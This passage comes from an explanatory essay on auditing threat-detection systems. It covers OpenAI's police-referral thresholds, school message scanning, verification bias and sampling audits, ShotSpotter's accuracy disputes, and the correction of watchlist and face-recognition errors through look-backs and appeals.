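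| Strict rule | 25 | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| Looser rule, if it finds more attackers | 800 | 6 | 4 | 794 |
| Looser rule, if it doesn't | 800 | 2 | 8 | 798 |

If the looser rule works, OpenAI refers 771 more harmless people and four more attackers to the police, or about 193 harmless people for each extra attacker. If the police stop only half of the attackers they hear about, that rises to about 386 harmless people for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. If the looser rule doesn't work, OpenAI refers 775 more harmless people and no more attackers. A miss like Tumbler Ridge could happen in either case, because the strict rule misses eight attackers in both.

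The risk among users whom OpenAI chose not to report is just as uncertain, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable users there were. If there were 100 and one committed an attack, the estimated risk would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If there were 10,000, it would be 0.01%.

A better argument for a lower threshold starts from costs and would be just as good if the shooting had never happened. With F now the cost of referring a harmless person, M the cost of an attack and e the chance that a referral prevents it, the earlier rule for acting, p > F / (F + M), becomes

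p > F / (F + e × M).

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral and e is one half, the threshold is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. On those numbers, OpenAI should report many people who will almost certainly never hurt anyone. If a needless referral does ten times as much harm because officers arrive with guns drawn, the threshold rises to about 2%. In the earlier example, the messages would then justify such a visit only when combined with the police record.

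OpenAI decides whether to refer someone to the police, who then decide how to respond. When it makes a referral, OpenAI should therefore state how strong the evidence is and, unless an attack seems close, ask the police to start with a records check.

To choose a threshold from evidence, OpenAI would need at least these figures:

| Figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for possible violence | No figure |
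| Accounts that a person reviewed, and how many they dismissed or banned | No figure |
| Accounts referred to the police | More than 200 in the third quarter of 2026; about 15 to 30 a year earlier, by press reports |
| What the police found after each referral | Two news stories that OpenAI offers as successes |
| Later violence by users whom OpenAI did not refer | Only cases that reach the news or the courts |

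Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a blog's summary of the October announcement, notes that OpenAI did not break down the referrals by place or outcome or give figures for earlier quarters. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that updates will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not specified which data.

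OpenAI already publishes counts of this kind for suspected child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page states that the company made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Outcomes are harder to count than reports, because police forces don't always tell a company what they found. The number of referrals alone can't show whether the looser criteria work, since the two looser rules in the table both produce 800 referrals.

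### The cost of reporting too much

School districts have more experience with software that scans messages for threats. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on programs such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts. In Tennessee, classmates had teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her family said she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little opportunity for anyone to decide that she was joking.

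According to the same report, Snapchat's software detected a Florida girl's joke about school shootings in a private post. The company told the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours. The Journal reported that OpenAI raised a similar concern, that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

Like the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, these arrests are a poor guide to the right threshold, because reporters chose them for how badly they ended. The figures from Lawrence, Kansas, are more useful. Gaggle sent the school district about 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. They took the other 400 or so seriously, a far higher share than at the school doors in Baltimore. But Gaggle also flags signs of self-harm, drug use and other problems, so those alerts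 are weak evidence of how many students were planning violence.

Chatbot conversations may be harder to judge than schoolwork. People use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, to understand the news and to describe anger they will never act on, and a reviewer in another country has no teacher to ask about the user. At Lawrence, an official who knew the student could dismiss a flagged essay in a minute, but a police officer who receives the same text from a technology company may feel obliged to visit the writer's home.

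### Privacy, public safety and Canadian law

The privacy argument concerns everyone who uses a chatbot, including the many people no reviewer will ever report. If users believe that confiding a dark thought may bring the police, some will stop doing it, and the chatbot won't be able to suggest a crisis line to people who might have called one. This effect is hard to measure and so easy to leave out of F. It is also a reason to keep the number of reviewers small and to let people appeal mistakes.

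On the other side, a chatbot company may be the only one to see that a person is thinking about killing people. A neighbour who had seen the same messages would probably have called someone. OpenAI was already reading the account and had judged it dangerous enough to ban, so most of the intrusion on the user's privacy had happened before any decision about a referral. Privacy is therefore a weaker reason for staying silent about this user than for limiting the scanning of everyone's chats.

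Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). If that was the reasoning, it was incomplete, because the number of similar cases alone doesn't show that any particular one should go unreported. Thousands of cases would be a good reason to sort them by risk and to agree with the police on how they would receive them. At its current rate, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year across an unknown number of countries.

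In February 2026 Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, and Solomon defended the idea of legally requiring companies to report threats. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes that their products encourage. Her party then lost power in the province, but on November 19 she was still calling for those changes and urging the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit.

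A duty to report would have settled the argument inside OpenAI only if its wording covered a credible threat with no date. The wording would also affect harmless users, because a company that can be penalized for staying silent but not for reporting a joke will report the joke, as the Tennessee school did. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that document a reasonable decision not to report, and by requiring companies to publish what happened to the people they reported.

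## Auditing the classifier as a whole

If the police told OpenAI what they found after each referral, the company would know how many of the users it reported were dangerous, but not how many dangerous users it had never reported. Most organisations learn the truth mainly about the cases they act on, so a classifier looks better than it is when they judge it by the incidents they know about.

### Cases nobody checks

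Medical researchers met this problem first. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only if a man's PSA blood test is above a set level, so they know little about cancer in men who score below it. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published an analysis of it in 1983. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that follows up only positive tests will overestimate the share of ill people the test catches and underestimate the share of healthy people it clears.

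Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

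| Decision | People learn the outcome for | They don't learn it for |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after a PSA test | Men with high scores | Most men with low scores |
| Bail | Defendants the judge releases | Defendants the judge jails |
| Bag search at a school door | Students whose bags staff search | Students who walk straight through |
| Police visit to a chatbot user | Users who attack anyway | Users who might have attacked without the visit |

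An auditor can still open a bag that staff let through. No auditor can check what a jailed defendant would have done.

In the million-case example, the software flags 90 of the 100 threats and reviewers approve 81 of those. Suppose that searches reveal all 81, and that two of the 19 missed threats are discovered because somebody gets hurt. The organisation would calculate from the threats it knows about that it catches 81 of 83, or 98%, when the true figure is 81%. Even excellent after-action reviews of the two known misses could leave it unaware of the other 17.

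Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes. Among people whose true condition is known, it calculates the share with the disease at each test result, then assumes the same share among unchecked people with that result. This fails if something other than the test result influenced who got checked. For example, if guards search the students who look nervous, those students are not a fair sample of everyone with the same score. When decision-makers act on information missing from the records, the data may give only a range of possible error rates, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives for certain measures of error. The simulations in the PSA paper showed that the corrections are also inadequate when a study contains few missed cases, and studies of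 rare threats always contain few.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose recovery is known from those whose recovery can't be observed because of a treatment decision, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the second group. An auditor of account bans could do the same, as long as the guesses are kept in a separate column from the known outcomes.

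### Drawing the samples

Random sampling avoids much of this trouble, because the auditor selects cases by chance. But 4,500 cases drawn from the whole million would include only about 45 alerts and probably no threats, so the auditor should take separate samples of the alerts that reviewers approved, the alerts they cancelled and the cases the software never flagged.

Before drawing anything, the auditor fixes the period, the software version and the threshold, and writes down what counts as a real threat. (Does a toy gun?) The results might then look like this:

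| Group | Cases | Sample | Threats found | Cases each one stands for | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved alerts | 2,081 | 500 | 20 | 4.2 | 83 |
| Cancelled alerts | 8,008 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Unflagged cases | 989,911 | 3,000 | 0 | 330 | 0 |

The last two columns weight the samples back to the population:

estimated threats in a group = threats found × cases in the group / cases sampled.

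Reviewers seem to have approved 20 of 21 threats (95%) without the weights and 83 of 91 (91%) with them. The weighted figure is still too high, because there were ten threats among the unflagged cases and the sample happened to include none of them.

Two people should label each case independently, without seeing the software's score, the reviewer's decision or each other's answer. A third person settles their disagreements and rechecks some of the cases they agreed on. The labellers also need a "can't tell" option. The auditor can then calculate the results twice, first counting those cases as threats and then as harmless, and publish both.

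Labelling errors distort the estimate most when they occur among unflagged cases. If labellers wrongly call one harmless case in 1,000 a threat, they will find about three false threats in 3,000 cases, which become about 990 in the estimate after weighting. Someone therefore needs to look for further evidence on every apparent threat before it is counted. Labellers can also overlook real threats, as people searching for rare targets often do, and the audit will then contain the same mistake the reviewers made.

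The auditor should calculate error rates separately for different groups of people, such as boys and girls or Black and white students. Small groups need extra sampling. If 50 of the sampled false alarms involve one group and reviewers approved ten of them, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The auditor also needs to know how many people from each group passed the cameras. Otherwise, the software at a school with twice as many cameras will seem twice as likely to flag a student.

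These results apply only to the version and threshold the auditor tested, so the organisation has to repeat the audit whenever it changes either. It can save some labour by running the new version on the old labelled cases, because the labels record what was in each bag and don't depend on the software. But developers must not use those cases to tune the software, and the audit also needs some new cases because what people carry changes.

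### The rule of three

Finding no threats in 3,000 unflagged cases sounds reassuring. If a share p of the unflagged cases are threats, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than 0.1% of the unflagged cases are threats. But 0.1% of 989,911 is about 990 misses. Since the software flagged about 90 threats, the share it catches could be as low as

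90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%.

It could also be 100%. After 150 hours of labelling, at three minutes a case, the organisation has learned almost nothing about misses.

Increasing the sample size reduces the uncertainty slowly. To be confident that the software missed no more than 100 threats, labellers would have to check about 29,000 cases and find no misses. That would take 1,460 hours and show only that the software catches at least 47% of threats. To lower the limit to ten misses, they would have to check more than 250,000 cases and still find none.

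Luck can also make the estimate too high. A sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one of the ten threats that the software missed. If it does, the estimate is 330 misses instead of zero.

### Better places to look

Banks have a similar problem with software that detects possible money laundering. Their analysts investigate a sample of transactions that came close to triggering an alert but didn't, a practice called below-the-line testing. If the sample contains suspicious payments, the bank has a reason to lower the threshold.

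Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged cases score just below the threshold and contain seven of the ten misses. A sample of 3,000 from this band has a 68% chance of including at least one miss, and each miss found represents about seven in the band, instead of 330. If the labellers find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20 misses in the band.

That limit doesn't cover the other 970,000 cases, and some of the worst misses may be among them. Software gives a low score to a weapon it has never learned to recognise, and no score to one that stays out of view, like the gun at Antioch High School. An auditor should therefore keep part of the sample for low-scoring cases, even though reviewing them will usually find no misses.

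Planted tests avoid the problem that real guns are rare. Unlike the test images inserted to measure reviewers, they test the whole system. After warning the police, someone carries a disabled gun past the camera or through the scanner. If the system catches 90 of 100 planted guns, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches between 82% and 95% of guns carried the same way. Measuring this from a sample of ordinary cases would take more work. The result may not apply to guns hidden in other ways, and a tester may not think of the hiding place a student would choose.

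A third method is to compare the alerts with incidents that other people recorded, such as emergency calls, hospital admissions or weapons that teachers found. Researchers and auditors have done this most often with gunshot detectors.

### How ShotSpotter works

ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking, uses microphones on street lights and utility poles to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out sounds that resemble gunshots, and the system locates each one by comparing the times and angles at which it reached several sensors. An employee at a review centre then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). In Chicago, police analysts passed the alert to the dispatch office, which sent officers.

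The reviewers have less than a minute to judge each sound. In a confidential manual obtained by the Associated Press, the company tells them to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". A compelling enough recording can outweigh everything else. The company introduced these reviewers in 2011 because the software sometimes gave false positives. Before that, it left the checking to police and dispatchers.

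In 2021, when SoundThinking published 291,726 gunfire alerts, it told the Associated Press (AP) that its reviewers disagreed with its gunshot-detection software about 10% of the time. Like any override rate, that figure doesn't show whether the changes made the alerts more accurate. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the AP that the company should test whether the software and reviewer together do better than the software alone. Morrison had worked on a study in which every human listener was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system. Gunshots may be different, and SoundThinking says its review of millions of incidents proves that people add accuracy. An outside auditor could test whether reviewers improve accuracy by using recordings of known gunshots and fireworks, with separate samples of the sounds that reviewers changed to gunfire and those they changed to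 something else.

### The prosecution of Michael Williams

A reviewer's change to a classification became part of a murder case. In May 2020 Michael Williams, 65, was giving his neighbour Safarian Herring, 25, a lift in Chicago when a bullet killed Herring. The police used a ShotSpotter alert to conclude that Williams had fired the shot in the car, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. Evidence from the pretrial hearings showed that the algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and that a reviewer had quickly relabelled it as a gunshot.

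Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Chicago has since agreed to pay him $500,000. In its statement on the settlement, SoundThinking (2026) pointed out that it was not a party to the lawsuit and that its system "identifies gunfire, not individuals". The company added that the arrest came nearly three months after the alert.

Somebody did shoot Herring, and if the microphones recorded that shot, the reviewer was right and the software was wrong despite its high confidence. But a correct label would not show who fired or whether the gun was inside the car. An audit therefore has to test each use of an alert separately, because an alert reliable enough to send a patrol car may be far too weak to support a murder charge. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) argues that the method has never had the testing that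 courtroom evidence needs.

### Two city audits

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which company reviewers had confirmed as probable gunshots. Police recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. (The report's summary mistakenly pairs 9.1% with the 41,830 total.) Nobody recorded what police found after the other 8,346 alerts. If all of those had been gun crimes, the share would be 26%, which would still leave about three-quarters of the alerts without documented evidence of one.

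The inspector general's staff also found that alerts could influence police long after officers had left the scene. They read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share an event number with an alert. In ten of them, officers cited the number of alerts in the area as part of their reason for the stop or for how they handled it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. Unconfirmed alerts were thus helping to justify searches of people unconnected to them.

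The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found a similar pattern. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of those shootings. Officers classed 47 alerts as unfounded, for example because firecrackers had set them off, and 771 as unconfirmed, meaning they couldn't tell whether there had been a shooting. They spent about 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

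Yet the company usually met its contract's target of 90%. The contract measures performance as

published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. Every published alert counts as a success, even if officers find a firecracker, but a miss counts only if the police learn of the shooting from someone else.

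False alerts raise the score under such a formula. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and had 30 known misses, which gave it a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%.

A fairer version would count only confirmed shootings in both the numerator and the denominator. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, which gives 88% under the contract. If police confirmed between 8% and 20% of those alerts, as they did citywide in the sampled months, the system caught between 36% and 59% of the confirmed shootings. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's own confirmation rate may have differed, but it shows how much of the 88% comes from alerts that nobody could confirm.

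### When officers find nothing

According to Smart Cities Dive, SoundThinking replied that the comptroller had chosen the wrong measures. The company's main argument is that someone may have fired a shot even if police find no evidence. A revolver leaves no casings on the ground, a gunman can pick them up, and a bullet may land where no one looks. The New York police agree, and add that an alert they can't confirm that night may later prove to have been a shooting, but they don't track how often this happens.

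The argument is sound. On the New York figures for June 2023, the share of alerts that were real gunshots could be anywhere from 13%, if all the unconfirmed ones were false, to 95%, if they were all real. But the argument applies equally to the company's claim of 97% accuracy, which an analytics firm commissioned by the company has checked. Officers who find an empty street can't confidently report a false alarm, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy.

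A comparison with phone calls can narrow the range, because officers who respond to a caller also often find nothing. Researchers at Duke University studied a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, that ended in December 2023. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* gives the figures as percentages, from which the numbers here follow approximately:

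| How police heard of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 call only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

If we assume that a genuine shot is equally likely to leave evidence whether a sensor or a caller reports it, and that every caller was right, then police can confirm 28% of genuine shots. The 9% confirmation rate for ShotSpotter-only alerts would then mean that about a third of those alerts were genuine, or fewer if some callers were mistaken. The assumption about evidence could be unfair to ShotSpotter, because people may be more likely to phone about shootings that leave a victim or a broken window. But ShotSpotter's alerts give a more precise location, which should make casings easier to find.

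The Durham data also show misses, which a review of the alerts alone would not have found. ShotSpotter had sent an alert for 46% of the confirmed gunshots that callers reported. It alerted police to 26 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, while callers reported 50. The system only detects outdoor gunfire, so it could not have detected some of these incidents, but the researchers attributed eight of the misses to human or system error. If the other 18 were all undetectable, the system caught 26 of the 34 incidents it could have detected, or 76%.

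This kind of matching depends on the quality of the outside records. In a 2016 study cited by the Chicago inspector general, Carr and Doleac found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call. That would make 911 calls a very incomplete check. However, the study used ShotSpotter's own data to count gunfire, so any fireworks misclassified as gunfire would make residents look less willing to call than they are.

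Live firing gives a more certain answer. Police in Pittsburgh fired guns in the city to test ShotSpotter, and *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), written by ShotSpotter employees, reports how accurately the system located the shots. Firing guns can measure missed shots and location errors, but testers also have to set off fireworks to measure false alarms. The people who run the test should not work for the company, and the company's reviewers should not know the test date.

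### Results from 2025 and 2026

More cities have since published figures, but they are hard to compare. Denver's police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts (26%) between 2020 and June 2026, according to *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (CBS News, 2026). They also made 655 arrests and recovered 721 firearms, about three for every 100 alerts. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports that 13.6% of 5,853 alerts in Detroit led police to a firearm, but only two led to an arrest. The records probably link alerts to guns in one way and to arrests in another, since it is hard to believe that officers found guns about 800 times and arrested someone only twice. Detroit's police chief has given the number of arrests in 2025 as both 78 and 256.

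The same Duke centre compared 18 months of ShotSpotter use in Fayetteville, North Carolina, to the 18 months before it, using 911 calls, the city's open data and the company's own tracking workbook (Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*). An auditor can use such a workbook to find errors the company knows about, but needs the other sources to find the rest.

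Even an accurate detector may not reduce crime. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* describes a federally funded study that compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had ShotSpotter with similar areas without it. Police collected more guns or ballistic evidence in the ShotSpotter areas, but the number of people shot did not fall and detectives did not solve more gun crimes. In Kansas City, officers were over 15% more likely to class reports of gunfire as unfounded in the area with sensors. The researchers couldn't establish why, though false alarms are one possible reason.

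Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that emergency response times then improved by 4.2 minutes in the areas that had been covered by sensors. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that response times also improved by about two minutes elsewhere, so the removal could account for at most 2.2 minutes. The company is right about that, and the same standard should apply when a vendor claims credit for an improvement.

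In November 2026 more than 72% of Chicago voters supported bringing gunshot detection back, and the city council voted 43 to 7 to speed up the purchase. Mayor Brandon Johnson wants to finish a pilot first to test whether the technology works, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025) reports that the city's call for bids requires a system to report incidents within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy". This could mean that 95% of alerts are real gunshots or that the system detects 95% of gunshots, and under New York's formula a vendor could reach 95% by sending more false alarms. The city needs to set a separate target for each measure before the pilot starts.

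Chicago also needs a right to the recordings. It does not own the data ShotSpotter collected there, a problem council members raised, as reported in CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). A city that receives only the alerts can count how many led to a confirmed shooting, but its auditors can't look for missed gunfire unless they can listen to a sample of the sounds the software and reviewers dismissed.

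## Correcting the harm and reopening similar cases

An audit may show that thousands of a city's alerts were false, but it does not undo the harm to the people those alerts affected. Some of them may still be on a watchlist, locked out of an account or awaiting trial because of an alert that everyone now agrees was false.

The organisation should first end any harm the mistake is still causing, by releasing the person, restoring the account or withdrawing the request to the police. It then has to tell everyone who received the alert that it was wrong, in a way they can't miss, since the principal at Kenwood overlooked the correction. It also has to get other organisations to correct their copies. The person affected needs to know too, because someone who never learns that software sent the police can't complain about it. Finally, the organisation should look for other people harmed by the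 same cause. This search, called a look-back, matters most when software made the mistake, because the same flaw has probably affected many similar cases.

### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for American terrorist watchlists. The form, quoted by Courthouse News, required agents to tick the lists on which a person should "NOT" appear. The agent did the opposite and accidentally put her on the no-fly list. An expert witness for Ibrahim, writing in Just Security, called the form's design rather odd. No classifier was involved, but computers copied the agent's mistake from one database to the next.

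On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport, recovering from surgery and needing a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her she was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

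Her troubles continued after that quick correction. On January 31 the State Department revoked her visa. An official there had a stack of pending revocations, including hers, with almost no supporting evidence. Finding out why the FBI was investigating each person would have meant phoning the agents one by one, so the official treated being under investigation as sufficient reason to revoke a visa. A colleague guessed that Ibrahim could probably get a new visa, but explained that the aim was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". In March an airline refused to let her board a flight to the United States. When she applied for a new visa in 2009, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the letter.

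The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the mistake on the form caused the revocation. The judge, William Alsup, found only that Ibrahim had reason to suspect a connection. She couldn't know whether there was one, because nobody would tell her what the records contained.

### Correcting every copy

The form's information went into the Terrorist Screening Database, which exports entries to lists that other agencies use. The court named eight of these, including the State Department's visa database and lists for Canada and Australia. Correcting the central entry did not automatically remove what it had already exported. If each of eight lists has a 95% chance of receiving a correction, independently of the others, the chance that all eight receive it is only

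0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

Ibrahim sued in January 2006. That year the government decided that she didn't meet its standard for suspicion, but the case took almost eight years to reach trial, with two appeals and long disputes over secret documents. The agent first learned of his mistake eight years after making it, when lawyers asked about it. As the trial opened in December 2013, Ibrahim's daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, was stuck in Kuala Lumpur because of another government error. Officials corrected that error quickly.

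In January 2014 Alsup ordered the agencies to search their databases for the designations from the 2004 form. They had to remove each one or add a correction in the same paragraph, then declare under oath that they had done so. The government argued that it had already fixed the mistake, but Alsup replied that checking again would do no harm.

A correction is hard to overlook when it appears beside the false entry, such as a status written across an alert's picture. An organisation that shares alerts can find uncorrected copies much more easily if it logs each recipient and the date they confirmed a correction. Recipients who passed the alert on need to keep the same log for the people they sent it to.

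### Redress for travellers

Ibrahim had tried the official complaints process before suing. She submitted a form in March 2005, and the Transportation Security Administration answered almost a year later that it had modified records where a correction was warranted. The letter didn't say whether hers had needed one. Alsup held that the response was inadequate because it gave her no assurance that anyone had traced and corrected the mistake.

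In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security replaced that process with the Travel Redress Inquiry Program, or TRIP. If a complainant's details match or nearly match an entry in the screening database, a redress unit at the Terrorist Screening Center checks whether the complainant is the person listed, whether that person should stay in the database, and whether they also meet the criteria for the no-fly list or for extra searches. In the procedure the court described, the unit used existing records and did no new fieldwork, though it might ask the nominating agency for more information.

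This process can help a traveller who shares a name with a suspect, because a date of birth may be enough to tell them apart. It works less well when the traveller's own entry is wrong. Someone who read only Ibrahim's form would have seen a valid-looking nomination, and would have had to ask the agent what the ticks meant to find the error.

In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the process was unconstitutional because it gave American travellers no notice of why they were listed. The following year the government began telling citizens and permanent residents who had been barred from a flight whether they were on the no-fly list. They could also ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, which the government could withhold or limit on security grounds. The change did not cover foreigners abroad, such as Ibrahim. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court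 ruled that taking a man off the list did not by itself end his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct.

### Which cases to reopen

Alsup's order corrected one person's records. But the form made the mistake easy, and other agents had probably made it too, so there was a good case for checking every nomination made on that form. If anyone had mentioned the mistake sooner, the agent could also have rechecked other forms from the same period.

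To define the group of cases to reopen, an organisation starts from the cause of the error and uses the decision records to find where that cause could have operated. Suppose a chatbot company discovers that version 3.1 of its violence monitor mistakes quoted song lyrics for threats. The search might go like this:

| Condition | Accounts left |
|---|---|
| Banned for violence between March 3 and April 20 | 50,000 |
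| Flagged by version 3.1, not the older version running alongside it | 40,000 |
| Flagged message contains song lyrics | 2,000 |
| Corrected version scores the message below the threshold | 1,600 |

At three minutes per account, people can review the last group in 80 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 50,000. The final condition is the riskiest, because the corrected version may still be wrong about some of the 400 accounts that condition excludes. The fault was noticed with lyrics, but it might also affect poems or film dialogue, so the company should check a random sample of the other 38,000 bans by version 3.1. If reviewers look at 300 and find no similar error, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean 380 more people.

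A wrong threshold is easier to trace. If someone set it at 0.60 instead of 0.70 for a week, the affected cases are those that scored between the two that week. If someone set it at 0.80, the affected cases are those the software should have flagged but didn't. The company can find these only if it kept the scores of unflagged cases and includes those cases in its look-back.

Reviewers should reopen the cases of people in custody first, then those of people awaiting trial or still on a list. When most decisions in a group are wrong and reversing a correct one would do little harm, it makes sense to reverse them all immediately and review them afterwards. A company can restore accounts it banned over lyrics this way, but probably not accounts whose users had also uploaded pictures of guns.

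OpenAI reversed a group of suspensions in June 2026. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, records that an unspecified problem had wrongly suspended some accounts. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. on June 5 and restored access by early evening, though repairing subscriptions and credits took longer. Just before 9 p.m. it announced that everyone affected should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it was finding more affected users. The cause may not have involved a threat classifier, but the log shows why an organisation should keep searching after it thinks it has found everyone affected.

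### Detroit's audit

Robert Williams's case led to a review of past police work. Detroit police ran a picture from surveillance video of a 2018 shop theft through face-recognition software, which offered Williams as a possible match. They then showed six photographs to an employee who hadn't been present at the theft, and the employee picked Williams. The employee was only comparing the photographs with the same video, so the choice didn't independently confirm the match, though it seemed to. The police arrested Williams, who was innocent.

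Detroit settled the resulting lawsuit in 2024 and paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent, reliable evidence before they hold such a lineup. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

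The settlement also required an audit of all cases since 2017 in which the police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Fortune (2024) reports that if the police find an arrest made without independent evidence, they must tell a prosecutor. Telling the prosecutor helps a person in prison only if the prosecutor acts on it or tells the defence.

In spring 2026 the police told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. They also said they had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. A finished audit should have produced at least a count of the warrants. Without that count and the number of arrests that lacked other evidence, outsiders can't tell how many cases like Williams's there were.

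Reading the old files should have been manageable. The department made 115 search requests in 2020, and its later figures imply about 100 in 2023. If other years were similar, there were fewer than 1,000 searches to trace, and only some led to a warrant.

The settlement defined the group by the type of decision, which was sensible because its lawyers already knew how a false match had led to an arrest. But it leaves out people whom police questioned or searched without a warrant. It also covers only one police department, although agencies across Michigan can ask the state police to run searches. A fault in the state's software or photo database would call for reviewing cases from all of them. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police how often Detroit had requested searches between 2020 and 2026, they said producing the records would cost $1,000.

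The new rules have had a clearer effect on current practice. Detroit made 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, one of which produced a lead. The drop will have prevented some false matches, but it does not help people harmed by earlier ones.

### What an appeal needs

A look-back finds people who haven't complained, while an appeal lets someone raise an error that the organisation doesn't know about, but only if they know what to dispute. A novelist told only that their account "violated our policies" can't know to explain that the flagged threats were dialogue. A useful notice identifies the message, the rule applied, whether software made the decision, and the process and deadline for an appeal.

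Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. That person should have any new evidence the user has sent and the power to reverse the decision. In a report on its practices in 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracks each account's violations and may close the account after repeated misuse, and that people review the appeals.

A dispute on OpenAI's forum shows what happens when a user can't see any of this. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, blamed a ban on the mass suspension and complained that OpenAI had refused the appeal without a human looking at it. Staff answered that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. We can't tell from the public exchange whether the ban was right. But support staff said they could not reopen a final appeal, even one decided before a broader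 fix. That is a bad rule for a look-back, because new evidence of a fault may be what the first appeal lacked.

### Why reversal rates mislead

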